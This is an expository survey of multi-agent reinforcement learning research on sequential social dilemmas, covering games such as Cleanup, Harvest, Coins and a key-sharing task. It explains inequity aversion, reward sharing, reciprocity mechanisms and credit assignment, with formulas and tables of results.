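Each $e$ is a running total of an agent's recent rewards. On every step, the old total shrinks by a fixed factor and the new reward is added. Two agents rarely eat at the same moment, so without this smoothing an agent would seem far ahead on the step when it eats an apple and level again on the next. Every agent can see all the running totals.

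The best weights Hughes and colleagues found were 5 for α and 0.05 for β. Suppose four agents have running totals of 2 and a greedy fifth has 8. The greedy agent loses 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 points per step for being ahead. Each of the others loses 5/4 × 6 = 7.5 points per step for being behind.

### Why the two games need different aversions

In Cleanup, aversion to being ahead solved the problem. In groups of five agents with this aversion, two came to clean large amounts of waste regularly, and the group's return was high. An agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty fastest by cleaning, because this produces apples for the others while it eats none itself.

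The penalty has a weight of only 0.05, but it recurs on every step. If running totals shrink by 2.5 percent per step, as they do in *Evolving intrinsic motivations*, an apple adds 1 to the total at first, and its shrinking contributions sum to 40 over time. Before discounting, an agent that stays ahead of everyone therefore loses about 0.05 × 40 = 2 points in penalties for an apple worth 1 point.

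The same aversion helped only slightly in Harvest, even when all five agents had it. Hughes and colleagues explain that income there depends on the exact arrangement of apples, which changes quickly, so being ahead is a noisy sign of having eaten too much. They also give a more general argument. Suppose that in the short run a cooperator earns *c* and a defector earns more, *d*. If *x* of the *N* agents cooperate, a defector is ahead of the group's average by (*d* − *c*)*x*/*N*, and its reward after the penalty is

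$$d - \beta\,(d-c)\,\frac{x}{N}$$

With no cooperators, the penalty is zero. In Cleanup, several agents learn to clean early on, so those that stay in the orchard soon incur the penalty. In Harvest, agents first learn to grab apples as fast as they can, so all are equally greedy and none is ahead.

Aversion to being behind works in Harvest because it motivates agents to use the fining beam. Fining takes points from the shooter but benefits everybody, so a selfish agent would leave it to others. Dong and colleagues call this a second-order social dilemma. In the example above, suppose one of the four modest agents fines the greedy one. The shooter loses 1 point, which leaves it slightly behind the other three, and the greedy agent's total falls from 8 to −42. The shooter's penalty for being behind drops from 7.5 to about 4.3 points per step, so it recovers the lost point almost immediately.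 The greedy agent loses 50 points around the time it was overeating, which is a much clearer signal than an apple failing to grow back later.

One agent with this aversion was enough to make a group of five harvest sustainably, but the group lost a large share of its reward to fines. In Cleanup the aversion had no such benefit, because fining an agent that isn't cleaning does not make cleaning more attractive.

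The reward in Harvest measures only a gap in income, not overeating. The fining agent would get the same relief if its target had picked its apples in a dense patch, where eating does no harm. The mechanism also seems fragile. When Dong and colleagues ran the original code on their own versions of the games, inequity-averse agents swung between cooperating and defecting in Cleanup with five agents, and did not learn to cooperate in Harvest with ten.

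### Letting evolution choose the reward

*Evolving intrinsic motivations* replaces the hand-written formula with a very small neural network whose inputs are the running totals of all five players. The network has only two units, each of which outputs a weighted sum of the inputs, or zero if that sum is negative. The intrinsic reward is a weighted sum of the two units' outputs.

The agents' policies learned within episodes as usual, while the reward networks' weights changed more slowly, through selection and mutation. When every agent had its own reward network and selection favoured agents with high individual returns, the networks evolved to reward selfish behaviour. In randomly drawn groups, these agents did no better in Cleanup than agents without any intrinsic reward, and only moderately better in Harvest. Giving all five players in an episode the same reward network, and selecting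 networks by the group's total return, fixed this. Policies still competed on individual return. Agents trained this way did as well as those with the hand-written inequity aversion.

The best networks differed between the two games. In Cleanup, one of the two final weights ended up near zero, so the output depended on a single unit. The paper interprets this as a simple preference for seeing others rewarded. In Harvest, both weights were large and had opposite signs. This suggests a more complicated rule, perhaps one that rewards an agent for others' gains up to a point and penalizes it when they take too much. Inferring a network's purpose from two weights is speculative. But the difference between the games agrees with what Hughes and colleagues found by hand, and it means that even a reward that specifies no action has to suit the game.

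### Judging others by one's own rewards

All these agents are told what the others earn. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, withhold that information and let each agent estimate it:

1. The agent trains a network to predict its own reward from what it saw, what it did and what it saw next.
2. It applies this network to another agent's observations and actions, which estimates what it would have earned in the other's place.
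3. It adds up these estimates in a running total for each agent.
4. It puts the totals into an ordinary social preference, such as inequity aversion or a purely benevolent preference for others to do well.

The agents therefore still need each other's observations and actions during training. They also need enough experience of their own, because an agent that only cleans may forget what eating an apple looks like. To prevent this, each agent stores its own rewarded moments and trains on them repeatedly.

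Mohamed and colleagues tried two ways of using the estimates. The first adds the social preference to the reward. The second keeps the reward the same but changes how the agent judges its actions. The agent's learning algorithm includes a critic, a network that predicts how much reward will follow from a given situation, and it reinforces actions that are followed by more reward than predicted. In the second method, an action also gains or loses credit depending on whether the other agents did better than predicted.

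They tested both in Cleanup, in Harvest and in a much simpler game called Escape Room. On each step of Escape Room, every agent stays put, pulls a lever or goes to the door. An agent that pulls the lever loses 1 point. If at least half the agents pull it at the same time, the door opens and each agent at the door gets 10 points. With five agents, three must pull, which leaves two to go through the door, so the best possible total is 2 × 10 − 3 = 17. Selfish agents never learn to pull the lever, because pulling it benefits only other agents.

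The table gives the group's total return, followed by the lowest individual return in the group. The inequity-averse agents use the first method, and the benevolent agents with estimated rewards use the second.

| Agents | Escape Room (5 agents) | Cleanup (5 agents) | Harvest (7 agents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | −0.3 / −0.3 | 248 / 5 | 211 / 28 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 17.0 / −1 | 1,530 / 0 | 657 / 1 |
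| Benevolent, estimated rewards | 15.7 / −1 | 1,286 / 83 | 416 / 9 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 17.0 / −1 | 964 / 96 | −1,935 / −771 |
| Inequity-averse, estimated rewards | 17.0 / −1 | 1,353 / 252 | 271 / 0 |

In Escape Room, estimated rewards work about as well as true ones. After reaching the open door once, an agent has learned that this earns 10 points and can recognise when another agent does it. But it was always the same agents who pulled the lever, and they lost a point each episode. Mohamed and colleagues then added a record of who had been ahead in earlier episodes, which made agents value their own gains less if they had been doing well. The agents then shared the lever-pulling, and the poorest earned 1.27 per episode instead of losing 1. The total reward fell to about 13 because the agents had no signal showing whose turn it was.

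In Cleanup, inequity-averse agents did better with estimated rewards than with true ones. Judged by past income, an agent that cleans looks far behind the others, although apples will soon grow for it too. With true rewards and a strong aversion to being ahead, agents stopped eating altogether, so the tuning procedure settled on a weak aversion. The version with estimates also credits each agent with the rewards the critic predicts it will earn next. This removes most of the apparent gap, and in this game it doubled the return of agents using estimates. Each of the five agents then took about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning.

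Harvest gave the weakest results, for two technical reasons. The first is that the reward predictor used image features that had not been trained to recognise rewards. Mohamed and colleagues took these features from what the policy had already learned, because each observation in Harvest is a large image and a separate reward-prediction network learned too slowly from the few rewarded moments. The second is the fining beam, which made the problem worse because a loss of 50 influences the predictor far more than an apple worth 1.

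Benevolent agents with estimated rewards still learned some restraint. They ate their apples at step 195 on average, versus step 46 for selfish agents. When an agent stripped a patch, its critic's value estimates for the other agents' positions fell, so that action received less credit. This comes close to detecting a harmful bite without counting apples. Using true rewards instead of estimates increased the total number of apples eaten, but nearly all the extra apples went to one agent.

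Two details make the Harvest results harder to interpret. Agents that only rescaled their own reward and ignored everyone else reached a total of 302 and left their poorest member with 31, more than any socially motivated group did. A decent result for the poorest agent is therefore weak evidence of cooperation in this game. The result for inequity aversion with true rewards, −1,935, also varied enormously between runs. It came from agents fining one another, the same behaviour that sustained cooperation in Harvest for Hughes and colleagues.

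### How much sharing a game needs

Willis and colleagues turn the question around and measure how much agents have to care about one another before a dilemma disappears. Each agent keeps a share *s* of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the other *n* − 1 agents:

$$R_i' = s R_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

At *s* = 1 everyone is selfish, and at *s* = 1/*n* everyone has the same team reward. The self-interest level of a game is the largest *s* at which cooperating is still the better choice for every agent. A low level means the agents must give away much of their reward.

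Willis and colleagues estimate this level by further training agents that have already learned selfish policies. They lower *s* in stages and look for the first value at which the group reaches its best performance. Starting from selfish policies makes the test harder, because agents have to leave a bad equilibrium rather than just avoid one.

With seven agents, Harvest recovered between 0.33 and 0.29. The group's average return was 295 at 0.33, with large differences between runs, and 540 at 0.29. The estimate for Cleanup is between 0.25 and 0.29. Agents therefore had to value another agent's apple at about 40 percent of their own in Harvest and about 50 percent in Cleanup. The estimates rest on five runs per setting, so this small difference could easily change with more data.

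These levels correspond to large angles of social value orientation. Under the formula that weighs an agent's own reward against the others' average, 0.29 is about 67° and 0.25 about 72°. In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, 34° was enough. An agent in a group of seven spreads its weight on others over six agents, so each gets only a small part.

When Willis and colleagues trained agents that had first learned each game alone, the level of reward sharing estimated to be just enough gave the best performance in both games, and sharing everything did no better. Like Guo and colleagues, they suspect that keeping some individual reward makes credit assignment easier. In Harvest, even the recovered groups collected fewer apples than one agent playing alone. All seven agents would have been better off if one had harvested as it did on its own and the other six had stood idle in an empty corner.

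The method can also show that a game is not a dilemma. Sharing rewards did not help in Externality Mushrooms, even though a green mushroom gives its eater less than a red one does but gives something to everybody. Mushrooms of the colour that agents eat grow back in greater numbers, so even a selfish agent gains in the long run if the whole group eats green ones. Agents trained from scratch with five players missed this because the benefit comes many steps later, through what other agents eat.

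### What outcome-based rewards take for granted

Agents can respond to each other's outcomes only if they can observe or estimate them. Demir and colleagues let agents see the running totals of those within view and pass on what they last heard about the rest. This worked about as well as constant access to everyone's totals. Estimating outcomes from a limited view is harder. When Mohamed and colleagues restricted each agent to a window of 15 by 15 squares, cooperation among inequity-averse agents collapsed. The reward estimates were as accurate as before, but the look-ahead now compared predictions based on different parts of the map, so agents reacted to reward gaps that did not exist. Adding the same look-ahead to agents with true rewards also ruined their cooperation.

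Comparing incomes also assumes that agents who behave alike earn alike. Demir and colleagues tested a version of Harvest in which an apple is worth 0.5 to five of the agents and 1.5 to the other five. Suppose all ten eat one apple every five steps and their running totals shrink by 2.5 percent per step. The totals then settle around 4 for the first group and 12 for the second. With an α of 5, each agent in the first group would lose about 22 points per step while earning 0.1, although it behaves like the others.

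In the experiment, inequity-averse agents in the low-reward group stopped moving altogether, and the high-reward group ate the remaining apples. Among agents with a target angle of social value orientation, which are penalised for unequal rewards, both groups fired their beams equally often. The high-reward agents were hit more, so the low-reward agents must have been aiming at them. In this version a hit removes the target from the game for a while, which narrows the income gap, so the reward gave low-reward agents a motive to attack agents that had done nothing wrong.

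The remedy is to compare how well each agent is doing by its own standards. Demir and colleagues rescale every running total using the lowest and highest values which that agent has had so far:

$$\tilde{e}_i = \frac{e_i - e_i^{\min}}{e_i^{\max} - e_i^{\min}}$$

After this change, both groups harvested actively, and the low-reward agents no longer singled out the other group. One weakness of the rescaling is that an agent that has never done well has a low maximum, so a mediocre income can look like success. Mohamed and colleagues tried a milder inequality in Cleanup, where two of five agents valued apples twice as highly. The agents still cooperated, but those two earned about twice the return of the others, whether the agents used true or estimated rewards.

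The timing of the intrinsic reward also matters. When Hughes and colleagues delivered it late, aversion to being ahead no longer helped in Cleanup, and aversion to being behind no longer produced effective policing in Harvest. Agents can also compare expected future rewards instead of past ones, and *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* reports that this gives higher and more equal returns than inequity aversion. In *Evolving intrinsic motivations*, however, the forward-looking version was generally worse and less stable, probably because it is useless until agents have learned to predict well. Past income needs no prediction, and in Harvest it gives an early warning, because a greedy agent's income jumps as soon as it overeats, long before anyone notices that the patch has stopped growing.

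## Collecting coins: judging a partner by counted acts or by estimated value

In Harvest, eating an apple does harm only when few other apples are nearby. The harmful act is easier to recognise in Coins, a game that Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) introduced in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*. Two players, one red and one blue, move around a five-by-five grid where red and blue coins appear. A player gets 1 point for taking any coin. If the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

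A player who takes a wrong-coloured coin gains 1 point, but the pair loses 1 overall. If both players take every coin they can reach, about half the coins are the wrong colour, and the gains and losses cancel out. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained cooperative policies on the sum of both players' rewards and defecting policies on each player's own reward, then played them against each other. The row player's average total was:

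| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 68 | −56 |
| Player defects | 109 | 2 |

These payoffs satisfy all the conditions for a sequential social dilemma, with both greed and fear, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

A designer who controls both agents can easily fix this. A penalty of more than 1 point for each wrong-coloured coin removes the temptation, and so does a social value orientation above about 27°, where the partner's loss of 2 outweighs the agent's gain of 1. But an agent that refuses to take wrong-coloured coins does very badly against a selfish partner (the −56 result). In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a well-known answer is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move. In Coins, the partner's previous move is only a step on a grid, so the agent must first work out how cooperative its partner has been.

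### Counting wrong-coloured coins

Eccles, Hughes and colleagues compared two ways of doing this in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*. They trained two types of agent together. An "innovator" learns only from the environment reward. An "imitator" also gets an intrinsic reward for being as cooperative as the innovator:

$$r_{\text{int}} = -(N_{\text{imitator}} - N_{\text{innovator}})^2$$

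*N* is a score for each agent's recent behaviour. In metric matching, the designer defines this score by hand. In Coins, an agent's score drops by 1 whenever the agent takes a wrong-coloured coin. The score also shrinks towards zero by 5 percent per step.

Suppose the innovator takes one of the imitator's coins. The innovator's score falls to −1 while the imitator's stays at 0, so the imitator's intrinsic reward is −1 on this step, −0.90 on the next, and so on. (Eccles and colleagues rescale these numbers before adding them to the environment reward.) The imitator can close the gap by taking one of the innovator's coins. Taking one first would have brought the same penalty, so the imitator has a reason to retaliate but not to start. The score fades by about half in 14 steps, which lets the pair return to cooperation.

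The same method needs a different count in each game. In Cleanup, an agent scores a point for each unit of waste it removes. In Harvest, each time it eats an apple, it scores the number of other apples nearby, up to three.

### The niceness network

The alternative is to learn the score. A "niceness network" estimates how much reward the imitator can expect in future, discounted for delay, given what the innovator is doing. It makes one estimate from the innovator's current state, *V*(*s*), and another that also takes account of the innovator's action, *Q*(*s*, *a*). The niceness of the action is the difference:

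$$n(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

If the imitator could expect 5 points before the innovator moved and 4.5 after, the niceness of that move is −0.5. The innovator's score is the sum of these values, with each value again fading by 5 percent per step. The designer does not have to specify which act is harmful.

The imitator must also score itself, which it does by feeding its own states and actions into the same network. This works only if both agents have the same actions, observations and payoffs. In Coins they don't, because the red player can take a red coin without harming anyone, while the blue player harms the red player by taking one. Eccles and colleagues swapped the coin colours in the innovator's observations so that each agent sees its own coins in the same colour. This didn't change the rules, but it required the designer to supply some knowledge of the game.

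Another problem is that the network trains only on the innovator's behaviour, so its estimates are unreliable for actions the innovator rarely takes. To limit this, the method penalises the imitator for choosing actions the innovator would be unlikely to choose. In Cleanup, this penalty alone did no better than selfish training, while the niceness reward without the penalty gave inconsistent results across runs.

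Eccles and colleagues used 100 episodes of Coins to check what the network had learned. Taking a wrong-coloured coin had an average niceness of −0.35, while all other actions averaged within 0.01 of zero. The network had clearly identified the harmful act, but −0.35 is much smaller than the actual loss of 2 points. The formula probably explains part of the gap. *V* is the average of *Q* over the innovator's usual choices, so niceness measures how far an action departs from the innovator's habits. If the innovator takes a nearby wrong-coloured coin four times out of five, *V* includes 1.6 points of the expected loss and taking the coin has a niceness of only −0.4. If it always took such coins, taking one would have a niceness of zero.

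But the network can also detect harm earlier than a count of coins, which changes only after a coin is taken. In one episode, it gave low values to steps that brought the innovator closer to the imitator's coin, before the innovator had taken anything.

### What the hand-written count gained

In Coins, a pair with either kind of imitator earned more than two selfish agents and took a larger share of coins in their own colours. In Cleanup, with one innovator and four imitators, the niceness network nearly matched the final performance of the hand-written count. The innovator periodically went to clean the river, and several imitators joined it. When Eccles and colleagues continued training several copies of the innovator together without imitators, the copies soon went back to free-riding.

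The count did produce much clearer imitation than the niceness network. Eccles and colleagues trained a separate model to predict the agents' actions and measured influence by the strength of the model's internal connections. The innovator's influence on the imitators was 0.97 with the count and 0.35 with the niceness network, compared with 0.27 between selfish agents.

The difference in results was largest in Harvest. With either method, the agents first became better at stripping the orchard, then learned restraint. Groups using the count recovered sooner, collected more apples and spread their harvest more evenly over the episode. Eccles and colleagues stopped the runs using the count once they were consistently ahead, so the size of the final gap is unknown. The harm from eating an apple comes much later and is hard for a network to trace, so it makes sense that the count, which has the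 designer's knowledge of that harm built in, would help most here.

### Tit-for-tat from two learned policies

Lerer and Peysakhovich had earlier built a version of tit-for-tat that also judges a partner by value but uses no intrinsic reward for imitation. It works as follows:

1. Before meeting its partner, the agent learns a cooperative policy and a defecting policy, using the two kinds of training described above.
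2. During the game, it starts with the cooperative policy. Whenever the partner makes a different move from the one the cooperative policy would have chosen, the agent simulates the game forward from both moves.
3. The difference in the partner's total reward is the partner's "debit", which the agent adds to a running total.
4. If the total passes a threshold, the agent plays the defecting policy for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained. It then cooperates again.

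Two of these agents averaged 63 points each in Coins, close to the 68 of unconditional cooperators. Against a defector, the agent lost 14 points instead of 56. Its partner scored 65 by cooperating and 32 by defecting. A selfish agent trained from scratch against it learned to cooperate.

Lerer and Peysakhovich compared the value-based agent with an agent called Grim, which judges actions instead of value. Grim defects for the rest of the game as soon as its partner makes a move that Grim's own cooperative policy would not have made. Two Grim agents averaged 2 points, the same as two defectors. Agents can cooperate equally well while taking different routes to a coin, but Grim treats a different route as defection. The value-based agent ignores the difference because the partner gains nothing from it. This is good evidence against judging a partner step by step, but not against metric matching,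 which depends only on the colour of the coins taken.

Eccles and colleagues acknowledge that this tit-for-tat agent cooperates better in Coins than either of their imitators. They think its abrupt switch between two distinct policies gives a selfish partner a clearer signal. But the agent has to run a simulator many times during play. Replacing the simulator with a learned value estimate is difficult because small errors accumulate in the running total. The estimate must also be accurate for moves that cooperators never make, such as taking a partner's coin. Lerer and Peysakhovich got a usable estimate by training on a mixture of cooperative, selfish and random behaviour, but simulation still worked better.

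Another method takes less computation because it doesn't estimate the partner's gains. In *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (2017), Peysakhovich and Lerer had an agent cooperate as long as its own total reward stayed above what it could expect with a reasonably cooperative partner. This worked just as well in Coins. It failed in a version of Pong where, when a player scores, the opponent loses 20 points one time in ten instead of 2 points every time. The average loss is the same, but the agent may not detect a defector until much of the game is over.

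Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) turned this kind of judgement back into an intrinsic reward in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*. Their "Reciprocator" tracks a balance: how much its partner's actions have raised its own expected return, minus how much its own actions have raised the partner's. Its intrinsic reward is this balance multiplied by the effect of its current action on the partner, so it gains by helping when the balance is positive and by doing harm when the balance is negative. In Coins, two Reciprocators earned about 8 points per 32 steps, compared with about 2 for an earlier method that models how a partner learns. The Reciprocator doesn't need swapped colours because it learns its partner's values from the partner's actual rewards, but it must be able to see those rewards.

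### Reciprocal Q-Augmentation

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) do without the partner's rewards in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*. Their agent learns a single value function, $Q(s, x, y)$, which estimates its own future reward in state *s* when it takes action *x* and its partner takes action *y*. To estimate the partner's reward, the agent uses the same function with the two actions exchanged:

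$$Q_{\text{coop}}(s, x, y) = Q(s, x, y) + \alpha\, Q(s, \hat{y}, x)$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the partner's response to *x*, as predicted by a separate network trained on the partner's past actions. The weight α sets how much the partner's estimated reward matters.

In one round of this Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection 1 each, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator 0. The agent adds its partner's payoff, weighted by α, to its own. If it expects its partner to cooperate, cooperating is worth 3 + 3α and defecting 4. If it expects its partner to defect, cooperating is worth 4α and defecting 1 + α. Either way, cooperating is better when α is above 1/3. This is the same calculation as for social value orientation, except that the agent has inferred the partner's payoffs from its own.

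Such an agent is easy to exploit, so Morri and colleagues also train a defecting policy by changing the plus sign to a minus. The agent keeps a running total of how far the value of its partner's actions falls short of what it would expect from a cooperative partner. When the total passes a threshold, the agent defects for a fixed number of steps and then cooperates again. Unlike the tit-for-tat agent of Lerer and Peysakhovich, it can learn both policies while playing.

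Morri and colleagues tested the method in four games:

- The Prisoner's Dilemma, played repeatedly.
- The Traveler's Dilemma, in which each player names a number from 2 to 10. If the numbers match, both players get that amount. Otherwise the player with the lower number gets it plus 2, and the other gets it minus 2.
- Stag Hunt, in which hunting together pays best but hunting alone costs a point.
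- CleanUp-Lite, a two-player version of Cleanup on a grid of four by five squares, where agents can also zap each other out of play for five rounds.

When two agents with the cooperative version played each other, they reached the best joint outcome in the first three games, even when their payoffs differed in size. In CleanUp-Lite, they had the highest total of the algorithms tested. The next table shows the results when the partner is a selfish learner using PPO, a standard training algorithm. The switching version shown here learned its policies during play.

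| | Best possible total | Total for two PPO agents | Cooperative version / PPO partner | Total for switching version with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 2 | 0.7 / 3.7 | 5.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 4 | 2.9 / 3.8 | 7.98 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 20 | 14 | 4.9 / 8.5 | 16.8 |

Switching prevented most of the exploitation and taught the PPO agent to cooperate. It was less useful in CleanUp-Lite, where the total was 14 for two PPO agents, 18 for the cooperative version with PPO and 16 for the switching version. This ranking is uncertain because there were only five runs and they varied widely. But the switching agent tried to zap its partner about twice as often as the cooperative one, and a zapped partner can't clean the river while it is out of play. Morri and colleagues conclude that switching helps less when the main difficulty is coordination.

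The method works only for two players who have the same actions and the same kind of incentives. The formula also exchanges the players' actions but not their positions, since both terms use the same state *s*. This doesn't matter in the matrix games, where players have no positions. But on a grid, the value of moving left from the agent's own square may be a poor guide to the value of moving left from the partner's.

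### Would this work in a corridor?

A value estimate is attractive for shared space because it could in principle tell a helpful step back from a pointless one without a hand-written rule. But none of the experiments with the niceness network, the tit-for-tat agents, Reciprocators or Reciprocal Q-Augmentation tests this. In Coins, the floor is open, and the dilemma is about who takes which coin, not who gets past whom.

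Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) came somewhat closer in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*. A robot shares a room with a cat that wanders at random, and either can harm the other in a collision. The robot estimates the cat's prospects by imagining that they have swapped places and applying its own value function. Robots that gave this estimate enough weight eventually learned to survive without harming the cat, though they learned more slowly than selfish ones. A plain penalty of 100 points for harming the cat also worked, since a collision is easy to specify. Bussmann and colleagues had to give the robot information about the cat even when it was out of view, and they had to program the swap by hand. *EMOTE* (2023) instead trains an "imagination network" to do the swap. Avoiding harm in either case falls short of negotiating a passage, and the cat never learns to expect anything from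 the robot.

Tit-for-tat has further problems in a corridor. Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that any cooperative policy for one player works with any cooperative policy for the other. In a corridor, "you wait while I pass" and "I wait while you pass" are both good plans, but if each agent follows the plan in which it waits, neither moves. Their debit also measures what the partner gained, so an agent that idly blocks the way would not build one up. Switching policies can also be harmful. Peysakhovich and Lerer give the example of an agent that cooperates by walking to the left side of a room and defects by walking to the right. If it keeps switching, it may end up in the middle with no reward, and in a corridor it would also be in the way. They suggest sticking with each policy for longer.

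Punishment can still work in traffic. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, gave a virtual self-driving car a policy that punishes a bullying driver enough to deter them, with as little loss to the car as possible. The policy discouraged human participants from bullying the car. It was computed from a model of the game, not learned through an intrinsic reward.

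The closest match to the corridor is in *Coordinate to cooperate or compete* (2016), by Kleiman-Weiner, Ho and colleagues. Two players on a small grid have to reach their own goals, cannot swap places, and lose a point for every attempted move. As in Gathering, no single move counts as cooperating. The model plans one set of moves for a pair that wants the best joint result and another for players who each look after themselves, then infers from a partner's moves which plan the partner is following. It can then play tit-for-tat with these inferred intentions. The model is given the rules and payoffs from the start, so it avoids the problem of learning accurate values. But in one layout a player has to go around the other, which leaves that player with 7 points and the one who waits with 9. The total is 16 whoever takes the detour, so joint value doesn't determine who should take it. The model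 learns from earlier rounds whose interests the pair has tended to favour, which gradually establishes a norm about who goes around.

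## Sharing one key: an act that can be named but not seen

Every method of judging a partner in Coins requires seeing some of what the partner did. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards (2026) study "hidden gifts", help that the agent who benefits cannot see. For example, a driver who comes home to a free parking space can't tell whether a neighbour chose to leave it. In their game, the designer can easily name the helpful act, and the program that runs the game can detect and reward it, so the game is a good test of whether naming the act is enough.

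### One key and two doors

The game is called the Manitokan task, after the effigies where Plains Indigenous nations of North America left goods for other travellers. Two agents move around a four-by-four grid. Each has its own locked door, but there is only one key. The agents, the doors and the key start each episode in random places, and an agent sees only its own square and the eight around it. It can move forward, turn left or right, pick up the key, drop it, or open a door.

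An agent gets 0.5 for opening its own door. When both doors are open, each agent gets another 1 and the episode ends. Otherwise it ends after 150 steps. The first agent to reach the key should therefore carry it to its door, open the door, drop the key and leave it alone while the partner uses it to open the other door.

"Drop the key" is one of six available actions, so it is almost as easy to name as cleaning in Cleanup. It has one condition, since a drop helps only after the agent has opened its own door, but the program can check that too. The partner can't recognise the gift, because a key on the floor looks the same whether or not anyone has used it. (On such a small grid, the partner may sometimes be close enough to see the key appear, so the gift is perhaps less hidden than its name suggests.)

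Selfishness is not the obstacle. Suppose both agents know how to use the key, each is equally likely to reach it first, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones. An agent's average reward is then:

| | Partner passes the key on | Partner keeps the key |
|---|---|---|
| Agent passes the key on | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Agent keeps the key | 1.0 | 0.25 |

An agent earns 0.5 more by passing the key on, whatever its partner does. The game therefore involves neither greed nor fear, so it fails the last condition for a sequential social dilemma. Unlike players in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents need no bonus to make sharing worthwhile and only have to discover that it earns them more.

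### Nine algorithms that did worse than chance

Malenfant and Richards trained agents with nine algorithms, running each one ten times. Each run covered 10,000 episodes in 32 parallel copies of the game. All the agents had recurrent networks, which carry some memory from one step to the next.

The simplest algorithm was a policy gradient method, which adjusts the probability of each action directly, guided by a critic. PPO works similarly but limits how far the policy can change in one update. Several of the others were designed specifically for credit assignment in teams:

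| Algorithm | How agents learn | What they did with the key |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | Each from its own reward | Dropped it rarely, with occasional joint success |
| IPPO | Each separately, with PPO | One dropped it more while the other dropped it less, back and forth |
| MAPPO | PPO with a shared critic | Opened their own doors but almost never dropped it |
| SAF | PPO with learned communication | Same as MAPPO |
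| COMA | By comparing an action with what the agent could have done instead | Dropped it occasionally, without joint success |
| VDN, QMIX, QTRAN, MAVEN | By splitting a team value between agents | Stopped dropping it, and ended up holding or avoiding it |

With all nine, the agents opened both doors less often than agents that chose actions at random, which did so in only a few percent of episodes.

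Training probably made things worse because of the order in which the agents had to learn. Dropping the key is rewarded only if the partner then finds and uses it. If the partner does so with probability *p*, the expected reward is about *p* × 1, and *p* is small while the partner is still acting almost at random. An agent that drops the key on the way to its own door also risks losing 0.5. It may therefore stop dropping the key before its partner has learned to use it. Malenfant and Richards also suspect that sharing value estimates added noise, because an agent that never got the key contributed only unrewarded experience.

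The evidence is weaker for some algorithms than for others. When Malenfant and Richards gave a lone agent one key and one door, policy gradient and PPO agents learned to open the door. A Q-learning agent, which chooses actions by their estimated value, never got above 50 percent despite extensive tuning. The four algorithms that split a team value build on Q-learning, so their agents may have failed at using the key rather than at sharing it. MAPPO and SAF are better evidence, because their agents learned to open their own doors and then kept the key.

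Nguyen, Malenfant and Richards (2025), in *Emergent Reciprocity Through Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found similar hoarding in a larger world. Four agents collected berries on a 30 by 30 grid, where each quarter had its own type of berry. Each agent's reward at the end of the episode depended only on its own collection and rose steeply with the number of different types in it, so all four could have gained by leaving surplus berries at a meeting place in the centre. Over 7,000 episodes of PPO training, the agents instead held on to berries for longer, and the rate at which they dropped them fell almost to zero. This hoarding could have been partly selfish, because a berry left for another agent brought the giver nothing unless others gave too, whereas in the Manitokan task an agent that keeps the key also forgoes its own share of the joint reward.

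### Seeing one's own actions

An agent in the basic game receives no explicit signal that it holds the key or that its door is open. Malenfant and Richards therefore repeated the experiment with both facts added to the agents' observations. They tested policy gradient, MAPPO, QMIX and COMA, and all four still did worse than random.

Each agent then received a record of its last action, which could show an agent that received the joint reward that it had dropped the key earlier. Policy gradient agents improved dramatically and did much better than random agents. MAPPO, QMIX and COMA didn't improve.

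It is odd that the record of actions helped when the key indicator had not. An agent that can see whether it holds the key could in principle infer a drop from the moment the indicator changes. Since the information was available in both tests, the record presumably made it easier for the network to use. That can't be the whole explanation, because three algorithms failed with the same record. Malenfant and Richards suggest that PPO's limit on policy changes makes it hard to follow a reward that shifts as the partner learns, but they leave the question open. Their PPO agents also had a different network from the policy gradient agents, which may account for some of the difference in results. COMA used the same type of policy network as policy gradient, so the difference between those two is more likely due to how COMA's critic assigned credit.

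Policy gradient agents did worse when given a record of their last two or four actions than when given only the last one, but they recovered with eight or sixteen. When Malenfant and Richards shuffled the record of eight actions, success fell almost to zero. The agents evidently relied on the order of events, which makes sense because dropping the key is useful after opening the door but usually a mistake before.

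The successful pairs had probably learned to depend on a fixed turn order as well as on sharing. Normally the same agent moved first on every step. When the two agents alternated moving first from one episode to the next, joint success fell sharply, and when the program chose the first mover at random, it almost disappeared. Malenfant and Richards think the agents became unsure who would get the key when both were close to it.

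### A correction for a partner that is still learning

Even with the record of actions, success varied a lot. Malenfant and Richards trace this to the joint reward, whose expected value depends on what the partner has learned so far. They split agent *i*'s expected reward into two parts:

$$J(\theta_i) = J_d(\theta_i) + J_c(\theta_i), \qquad J_c(\theta_i) = \mathbb{E}[\gamma^T r^c]$$

Here $\theta_i$ are the adjustable numbers in the agent's policy network, $J_d$ is the expected reward from its own door, and $J_c$ is the expected joint reward $r^c$, discounted by γ for each of the *T* steps until it arrives. An agent can learn $J_d$ without help, but $J_c$ changes whenever the partner's policy does, so the same key drop may be worth little in one week of training and a lot in the next.

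Their correction adds a second term to the ordinary policy gradient, written here as $g_i$:

$$g_i + \mathbb{E}\left[\Psi_i\,\frac{\partial^2 J_c(\theta_j)}{\partial\theta_i\,\partial\theta_j}\right]$$

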